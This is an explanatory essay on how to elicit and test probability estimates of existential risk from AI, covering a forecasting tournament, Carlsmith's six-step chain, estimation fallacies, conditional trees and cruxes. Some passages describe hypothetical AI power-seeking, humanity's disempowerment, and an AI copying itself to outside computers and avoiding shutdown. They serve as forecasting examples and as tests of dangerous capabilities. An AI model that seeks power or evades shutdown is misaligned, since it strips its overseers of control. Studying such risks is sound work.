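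Their evidence is that people who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that these people also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. The first pattern agrees with the 2022 design paper's prediction that forecasters would rely more on their favourite theories when feedback was a long way off. This counts in the prediction's favour because Karger and colleagues made it before the tournament began.

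Neither pattern is conclusive. If Elena thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s, she should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, however fairly she weighs the evidence. The result also depends on how we measure "extreme". The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). For 2100 it was only eight times as high, although the gap in percentage points was larger. Not all of these experts were very worried about AI, but the comparison shows that a group can look more extreme at short range when we measure by ratio and at long range when we measure by percentage points.

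People often assume that others agree with them, whether or not they have looked for confirming evidence, which could explain why the worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts. Both findings are about the worried participants, so they don't show whether the sceptics weighed the arguments any more fairly.

Participants gave more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that attempts at persuasion had nearly stopped working after a couple of weeks, yet they dragged on for almost three months. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people, instead of dozens of questions. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he recalls that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough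 to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality, but who began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, others blamed fatigue and weak incentives. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post in the discussions. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. He usually waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes seemed hasty. Another participant wished for live calls, because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. A participant who had raised the problem of fatigue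 thought other causes were stronger, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether working in separate teams first had made people loyal to their group.

The quality of discussion also varied. In comments under the post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, one participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined in. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A third participant found the best discussions in the later stages.

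Dropout may also have affected the results. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who remained were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could help explain the large initial gap between the groups, but not its persistence.

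The institute's later project with both sceptics and people worried about AI tested the fatigue explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that it had 22 participants and that the worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on this one disagreement. Karger told 80,000 Hours that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates had hardly converged. He saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have made a difference.

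This makes it unlikely that tiredness and hasty notes were the main reason for the deadlock in 2022. It doesn't show that people were looking for confirming evidence, because participants in the later project had to wait just as long for feedback about 2100. To test that explanation, organisers could randomly assign some forecasters questions that resolve within months and others similar questions that resolve in decades, then show both groups the same new evidence. If the first group changed their forecasts more, distant deadlines would be at least partly to blame.

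## Breaking the estimate into steps

Two people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and 0.38% may not know what they disagree about. One of them might expect powerful AI sooner, or be less confident that people could regain control of it. An interviewer can find out by *decomposition*, which means describing the catastrophe as a chain of conditions, asking for the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities.

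Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If A has a 50% chance, B has a 40% chance when A happens, and C has a 10% chance when both happen, the chance of all three is 2%. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it can't be wrong, but people can put the wrong numbers into it.

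### A six-step argument about AI

The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that such systems will have the wrong objectives and seek power to achieve them.

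| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
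| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each number, so critics can dispute his reasoning as well as the total. For example, he didn't go above 65% on the fourth step, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. He put 40% on the fifth because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control.

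He also called the result unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, so even after breaking the estimate into steps, he still had the problem that Ben has with his 10%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, the kind of revision he later argued people should try to anticipate. His note gives only the new total, but the original figures limit which changes could explain it. Certainty about the first step would have raised the product only to 7.9%. A reader who thinks such systems are already feasible would start from that figure. A change to a single step could have brought the total to 10% only if the third or fifth rose from 40% to about 78%. More likely he changed several steps, or gave more weight to routes outside the chain.

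Analysts can also divide the same story differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has separate claims for whether AI systems will develop the wrong goals and whether they will then seek power, and adds one about whether they will know that they are in training. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This version drops the condition about strong incentives, so it should be at least as probable as the six-step version, which gave 5.1%. His three-step estimate was slightly lower instead, though he rounds both to 5%. But he was already used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that the number of steps makes no difference.

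### Other people's numbers for the same steps

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters the questions, and they last revised their answers in May 2023. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with the answers of reviewers Daniel Kokotajlo, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

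| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

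The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith overall, but they gave higher probabilities for the first three steps. Their probabilities for those steps multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that dangerous systems would be built and would tempt people into using them, but much less likely that people would fail to contain the damage. Arguments about containment are therefore more likely to change their minds than arguments about AI timelines.

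The sixth step, unlike the others, is mostly about values. A person who thinks AI systems might run the world well could answer 40% while agreeing with Carlsmith about everything that will happen. A good forecasting record is little help in answering this question.

Thorstad's very low total comes mainly from two steps. If he had used 40% for both the difficulty of building safe systems and the spread to full disempowerment, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7%, or 32,000 times higher. A survey of totals alone would have shown how much they disagreed, but not which steps they disagreed on.

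### How a chain can make the risk look too small

Every extra step with a probability below 100% lowers the product, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by describing it in enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

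Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is failing to condition each stage's probability on passing the earlier stages. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10% chance at each. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing rises to 82% for the second stage, 89% for the third, and about 90% for the rest. The product is then 27%, about 17 times the first estimate.

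Carlsmith's steps may be linked in the same way. If AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage, governments and companies have probably handled the problem badly, and they may well handle the next stage badly too. Someone who pictures today's institutions when estimating the probability of the fifth step will set it too low. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than being surprised does.

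People also avoid extreme probabilities. A person who is certain of every step but gives each one only 90% will get 53% from a chain of six steps and 12% from a chain of twenty. The same habit can raise the estimate of risk if the steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. Nate Soares, who gave the highest total among the reviewers, thought that survival is the outcome that needs a series of things to go right. If it needs six, and the same person gives each one 90%, her estimate of catastrophe will be 47%. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of survival, but he did it by subtracting each of his probabilities from 100%, which can't change the answer.

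The third mistake is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

Some of the people Yudkowsky criticised weren't persuaded, including Jeff Kaufman. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work as an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones, and had left out alternative routes because he found them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed,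 a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting research, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

The Trump example isn't decisive either. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and the markets had seen months of polls and results that Silver hadn't. But much of that news was what Silver should have expected if Trump got through four stages, so the example still illustrates the failure to condition. All three mistakes are in how people fill in a chain, and an interviewer can check for each.

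### How stories and lists can make it look too large

People who judge a whole story at once, without multiplying, often err in the other direction. The *conjunction fallacy* is to think that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a test of it on professional forecasters. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

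An invasion followed by a suspension of relations can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because relations might also break down for some other reason. But the suspension is easier to believe when the reader is given a cause. The same thing may have happened in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median doubled when the question named a loss of control. Someone who has just read Carlsmith's six steps as a story may therefore give a direct estimate that is too high, even if the product of her own six numbers is too low.

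Detailed reassurance can mislead too. Suppose an official says a technology is safe because of five safeguards, all of which must hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding given that the others do, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens. With seven independent hazards of 10% each, for instance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Extinction has several possible causes, so he expects people's intuitive estimates of its probability to be too low.

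Listing the causes reminds people of them, but it can also inflate their estimate of the total probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that the probability people assign to an event depends on its description as well as on the event itself. Splitting the event into explicit possibilities raises its judged probability, and splitting the alternative lowers it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and divided 100% among possible diagnoses. Half of them saw gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category an average of 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined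 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one.

Those doctors may have forgotten some diagnoses until they saw them on the list. Forgetting can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv how long a heart attack patient would live. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four periods, which together covered every possibility. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were above the frequencies in the medical literature, so spelling out an outcome doesn't automatically make the estimate more accurate. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%.

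By analogy, we would expect separate questions about AI, pandemics and nuclear war to produce a total that is too high. But in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for the separate causes added up to less than their median for the total. This doesn't refute support theory, because comparing medians is only a rough test and experienced forecasters may be better at keeping a total in mind. However, an organiser can't correct for the effect by reducing every total by a fixed amount. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For existential risk, that means listing the ways people might prevent or survive a disaster alongside the ways it might happen.

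### Allowing for a mistaken calculation

A chain can also consist of physics instead of opinion. Ord and colleagues, whose warning about flawed arguments came up with very small probabilities, put the allowance for error into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A). One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a particle that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is about a 0.3% chance of at least one. Nobody knows how dangerous the collider would be in that case, but suppose that the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000. Then

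P(X) = 0.000000002 × 0.997 + 0.0001 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 1 in 3 million. The second term is 150 times the first, so making the physics more precise would hardly affect the answer. The calculated figure would matter more than the allowance for error only if the risk given an error were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

An error rate of 0.3% isn't pessimistic. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. The collider argument also turned out to have a flaw. It relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Moon or the stars, but even if such disasters were common, people could only observe a world that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this five years after the collider started running. They estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year, so it still appeared small even though the original argument was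 unsound.

When the calculated risk is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, but it can be much higher. This is a reply to an objection Ord and colleagues consider, that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Allowing for mistakes changes moderate estimates much less, proportionally. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a reviewer has badly misunderstood AI risk, and that the risk would then be 1%. Allowing for this adds 0.01 percentage points to Thorstad's total, making it about 500 times higher, and lowers Kokotajlo's from 65% to about 64%.

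Independent arguments help more than further checks of the same one. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. First, they should evaporate almost at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays and survived. Third, if they could shed their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail, but the probability of disaster in that case, P(X | not A), remains a guess.

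### Comparing the product with the direct answer

The simplest use of a chain is to check whether a person's estimates are consistent. The interviewer asks separately for the total probability and the probability of each step, multiplies the steps, and compares the product with the total. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters to make this comparison themselves and to say which answer was higher.

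The group gave a total of 1%, but its median answers for the steps multiply to 0.2%. This gap could arise even if every member's answers were consistent. Suppose three forecasters estimate a chain of two steps. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median answer for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. A test of consistency has to compare each person's total with the product of their own answers for the steps.

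Nine of the twelve reviewers gave figures for all six steps. For eight of them, the product is close to the stated total. We can learn little from this agreement, because they could have calculated the total from the steps. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. He may think that routes outside the six steps account for the other 21 percentage points, or that multiplying understates the risk, since his review raised the multiple-stage fallacy. An interviewer who noticed the mismatch would have reason to ask him which it is, but couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which number to trust.

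People can also choose probabilities for the steps that multiply to the total they already gave. Ben, who chose 10% because it felt right, can write 68% for each of six steps and get 10%. To make this harder, the interviewer can ask for the steps several weeks before or after the total, and keep the product hidden until she has both. She can also give some people three steps and others six, to see whether the number of steps affects the result.

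Suppose Ana and Ben both fill in Carlsmith's steps for 2100. Each answers 70%, 80%, 40%, 50%, 30% and 90%, which multiply to 3%, although both had said 10% when asked directly. The interviewer asks about other routes, and Ana adds 2% for AI systems that people deliberately use to seize power. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage. Ana realises she would trust governments much less by then, and raises the fifth step from 30% to 60%. Her steps now multiply to 6%, or 8% with the other route, and she lowers her direct answer from 10% to 8%. Ben raises every step a little until the product is 10%, but can't name anything he had overlooked.

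## Testing an estimate against hypothetical future events

Ana raised her probability for one step when the interviewer asked her to imagine that AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage. The same kind of question can test an overall estimate that hasn't been broken into steps. In a *hypothetical test*, the interviewer names an event that could happen by a certain date and asks for three probabilities: that the event will happen, that the catastrophe will follow if it does, and that the catastrophe will happen if the event doesn't. Together, these answers imply an overall probability of catastrophe, and the interviewer can check on the spot whether it matches the person's earlier estimate.

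### The weighted average

Suppose Gita puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 5%. The interviewer asks her to consider the possibility that, by 2030, an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and its developers can't shut it down for a month. Gita gives this a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 15%.

Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the event. Then

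P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*).

Gita's present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. An escape contributes 0.2 × 15%, or 3 of her present 5 percentage points. The other 2 points must come from the 80% chance that there is no escape, so if 2030 passes without one, she should halve her estimate to 2% / 0.8, or 2.5%.

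Many people would say 5% instead, because it feels as though nothing has happened. But the weighted average would then be 7%, which contradicts Gita's present estimate of 5%. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer is wrong. She might raise her present estimate, accept that a few quiet years would reassure her, or decide that an escape would worry her less than she thought.

Gita's answer also can't be higher than 25%, which is her 5% estimate for the catastrophe divided by the 20% chance of the escape. If she said 40%, she would be giving an 8% chance to both happening, which is more than the 5% she gives to the catastrophe overall. This is the conjunction fallacy again, and practised forecasters commit it too. When McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) put questions like these to superforecasters in *Conditional Trees*, the forecasters often exceeded this limit at first, and the survey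 software had to prompt them to revise.

Some hypothetical events should not change a person's estimate. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk from AI at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but her risk estimate would stay at 3% if that happened. An interviewer can include a few such events among the others. A person who raises her estimate after every alarming event, relevant or not, is probably reacting to how alarming it sounds.

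### How strong the evidence would be

Gita's answers also imply a *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more probable the event is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To find it, we divide her odds after the event by her odds before it:

(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.4.

This ratio comes from two other probabilities. If a catastrophe is coming, the chance of an escape by 2030 is 0.2 × 15% / 5%, or 60%. If no catastrophe is coming, it is 0.2 × 85% / 95%, or about 18%. Gita never stated either number and may not agree with them, so the interviewer can ask her for the first one directly: "Suppose AI does cause a catastrophe by 2100. How likely is it that a system had escaped by 2030?" If Gita says 20%, the same chance she originally gave an escape, then an escape would not be evidence for or against a catastrophe, and she has no reason to go up to 15%.

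Likelihood ratios also make it easier to compare people whose initial estimates are far apart. Hugo puts the risk at 0.1%. If he thinks an escape would be as strong a piece of evidence as Gita does, he should raise his estimate to about 0.33%. His estimate would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point and hers by ten points, but both would be giving the escape the same weight as evidence.

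### Expecting to become more worried

In 2023 Carlsmith applied the weighted-average rule to people's worry about AI. He had noticed that people who hadn't been worried became worried whenever a company released an impressive new model. This is reasonable if the model is better than they expected. But someone who already expects AI to improve, and knows that seeing the improvement will worry her more, should be more worried now.

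He imagined someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If she says 10%, she is leaving out her own expectation that GPT-6 will be scary smart.

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because distant events feel abstract. Asked today, the same person might guess that she would put the risk at 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary-smart and at 10% if it didn't. If she thinks a scary-smart GPT-6 is 80% likely, her overall estimate is 18%, which obeys the rule. Then she uses the model, is frightened, and says 50%. Her earlier estimates were consistent, but she had predicted her own reaction badly. Carlsmith compares this to recruits who know that war is terrible and are still shocked when they see it.

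He had done something similar himself. His original estimate of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once the advanced systems he was worried about existed. He was predicting that he would look at machines that outperform people at science and strategy and be 92% confident that no existential catastrophe would follow. When he noticed this, he didn't believe he would be that confident, so he raised his overall estimate.

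The rule also limits the probability of large increases. The chance that someone's estimate will ever reach *x* times its current value is at most 1 in *x*. Someone at 1% today can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If she thought there was a 20% chance of reaching 10%, those futures alone would contribute 2 percentage points to an average that should be 1%. This is a severe test for very low estimates. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%, so he can give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance to ever finding evidence that raises it to 1%.

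### Changes a consistent person can expect

The rule applies to the average of her future estimates, so she can still predict which way her estimate will probably move. Suppose she is on a river and thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. She should be 80% confident that she will see no sign and become more worried. But her estimate would then rise only to 10%, and the 20% chance that it will fall to zero balances the increase.

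A sceptic about AI risk can be in the same position. If she thinks that very advanced AI is likely and has a small chance of killing everyone, she should expect her estimate to rise gradually as such AI gets closer, but not to jump to 50%. She should then expect it to fall if all goes well.

Estimates can also fall predictably. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a year for the next 25 years, and zero after that, should put the total risk at 22% today. If no existential catastrophe has happened in ten years, she should put the remaining risk at 14%.

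Repeated swings are harder to defend. By the 1-in-*x* limit, the chance of a rise from 20% to 30% is at most 67%. The same limit, applied to the probability of survival, means the chance of a fall back to 20% is at most 87.5%. So the chance of going up and down ten times in a row is at most about 0.5%. A person who expects to do this over the next few months, depending on her mood, is not following evidence. A kinder explanation, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that people can think about only some of the evidence at a time. In that case, an interviewer should ask on several days and average the answers.

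The rule can be applied too strictly. A nervous flyer knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to think so today. The rule covers only changes that a person now regards as sensible responses to evidence. Carlsmith accepts this, but he generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. He will also count it as evidence if he turns out to be less frightened than he expected.

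People also don't carry a complete set of probabilities in their heads. Asked for the chance that the next US president will be a potato, someone might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and a second later 1 in 10⁴⁰. By the 1-in-*x* limit, she should have thought such an increase almost impossible, but she has only made up two tiny numbers. A real change of mind can also break the limit. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He suspects that the 5% was simply wrong. Someone who finds strong reasons for worry shouldn't keep a low estimate to stay consistent.

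### How much an event would settle

An interviewer with time for only a few events should pick those most likely to be informative. A question's *value of information* is how much its answer is expected to improve a forecast, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

The Brier score gives a simple version. If Gita's 5% is right, her expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Once she knows whether an AI system has escaped, she will be at either 15% or 2.5%, and her expected penalty will be

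0.2 × (0.15 × 0.85) + 0.8 × (0.025 × 0.975) = 0.0450.

Knowing the answer to the escape question is therefore worth 0.0025. That is about 5% of the whole 0.0475, which a perfect oracle would remove by telling her whether the catastrophe will happen.

McCaslin and colleagues use the logarithmic score instead. For each answer, they calculate

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

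where *p* is the person's present estimate and *q* is her estimate after learning the answer. This is the same expression that gave the cost of a dishonest forecast under that score. Here it is the cost of sticking to the old estimate. The value of information is the average over the two answers:

P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)).

For Gita this comes to about 0.020, and the oracle would be worth 0.199, so the question provides about 10% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because the raw value is always tiny for someone whose starting probability is near zero.

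Under either score, a dramatic event can be worth less than an ordinary one. An event that would raise Gita's estimate from 5% to 90%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, is worth 0.0007 on the Brier version, less than a third of the value of the escape question.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews could produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The interviewee then thought of events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would raise this estimate a lot. She chose the best one and said what her estimate would be if it happened.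 Assuming it had happened, she then looked for a second, later event, and sometimes a third. The result is a *conditional tree*, a branching diagram in which each event changes the probability of what comes after it.

The interviewees could win $1,000 for one of the best questions. They still tended to suggest dramatic and unlikely events, and few had experience writing precise forecasting questions. A separate team turned their ideas into 75 questions with definite conditions, and sometimes loosened the conditions to make an event more probable.

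Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question in the first round, then about 20 minutes each on a shorter list. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%. The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Event | Average chance of the event | Average multiple of the risk if it happens | Share of the maximum value of information |
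|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident, and experts see no useful response | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or the internet | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that was seeking power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (from a website) | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
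| By 2030, AI systems make many purchases on their own | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored above all ten website questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

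The ninefold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the interview questions for 2030 supplied, on average, only about 1.2% of what an oracle could. Their advantage over the website questions is also unsurprising. The website questions weren't written to shed light on extinction, and the researchers chose them for their popularity but chose many of the interview questions for scoring well in the first round.

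A single person could also change the results a great deal. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of banking and voting, but said that if it did, her estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven averaged no change, so her answer alone raised the average to the 13 in the table.

The same superforecaster had rated that question much lower two months earlier, in the one-minute round. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds' values of information was 0.03, about what random answers would give. We would expect some disagreement, because the second round allowed more thought and the wording of some questions had changed. For the later dates the correlation was 0.99, but this seems to come mostly from a few very high ratings. For the questions with low ratings it was only 0.1 to 0.4. An interviewer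 who runs a hypothetical test once may learn little about what would really change someone's mind.

Eleven worried experts, whose average estimate was 17%, rated random selections from the shorter list. They found the questions about 2050 to 2070 more informative than those about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.6%). The event they found most informative was that by 2070 nobody has built a highly capable AI system that also passes tests of whether it shares human aims. If that happened, they would multiply their estimates by 1.5 on average. The superforecasters would cut theirs by a fifth, possibly because they took the event to mean that nobody had built such capable AI at all. An interviewer who asked only for the new estimates might not discover that the two groups were imagining different futures.

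### Looking for events that would settle a disagreement

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI to look for cruxes together, a format called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The same project tested whether fatigue explained the deadlock in the 2022 tournament.

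Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven worried experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and proposed events, mostly due by 2030, that would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

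The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such model. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

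The best crux would do disappointingly little, but there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose Ines and Hugo both give an event a 20% chance.

| | Risk now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Hugo | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 42 | 19.5 |

The expected gap is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5, which is 24 points, the same as today. Each person's later estimates have to average out to their present one, so if both give the event the same probability, the gap between them also has to average out to its present size. They can expect to get closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Ines gives it an 80% chance, and would go to 28% if it happened and 13% if it didn't, while Hugo's answers stay the same. The gap would then be 25 points if the event happened and 12.5 if it didn't. If we give the event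 a 50% chance, midway between their probabilities, the expected gap is about 19 points.

A good crux for two people is therefore an event they make different predictions about. Participants in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI in the near future and disagreed only about its later consequences. In the later project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, so they can't expect its arrival to reduce their disagreement. They disagreed much more about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in its summary that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

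A group of questions might work better than any single question, but the participants didn't say how they would respond to combinations of events. In the conditional trees study, seven of the superforecasters did this for a set of four events. Their average estimate would be multiplied by about 11 if all four happened and would fall by about 70% if none did.

Another informative crux in both groups was whether people on their own side would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a participant would assume that those who changed their minds had learned something important. She might also just want to agree with them. An interviewer can ask what she thinks they would have learned. If she has no idea, her estimate depends on other people's judgement, and their reasons are the ones that need testing.

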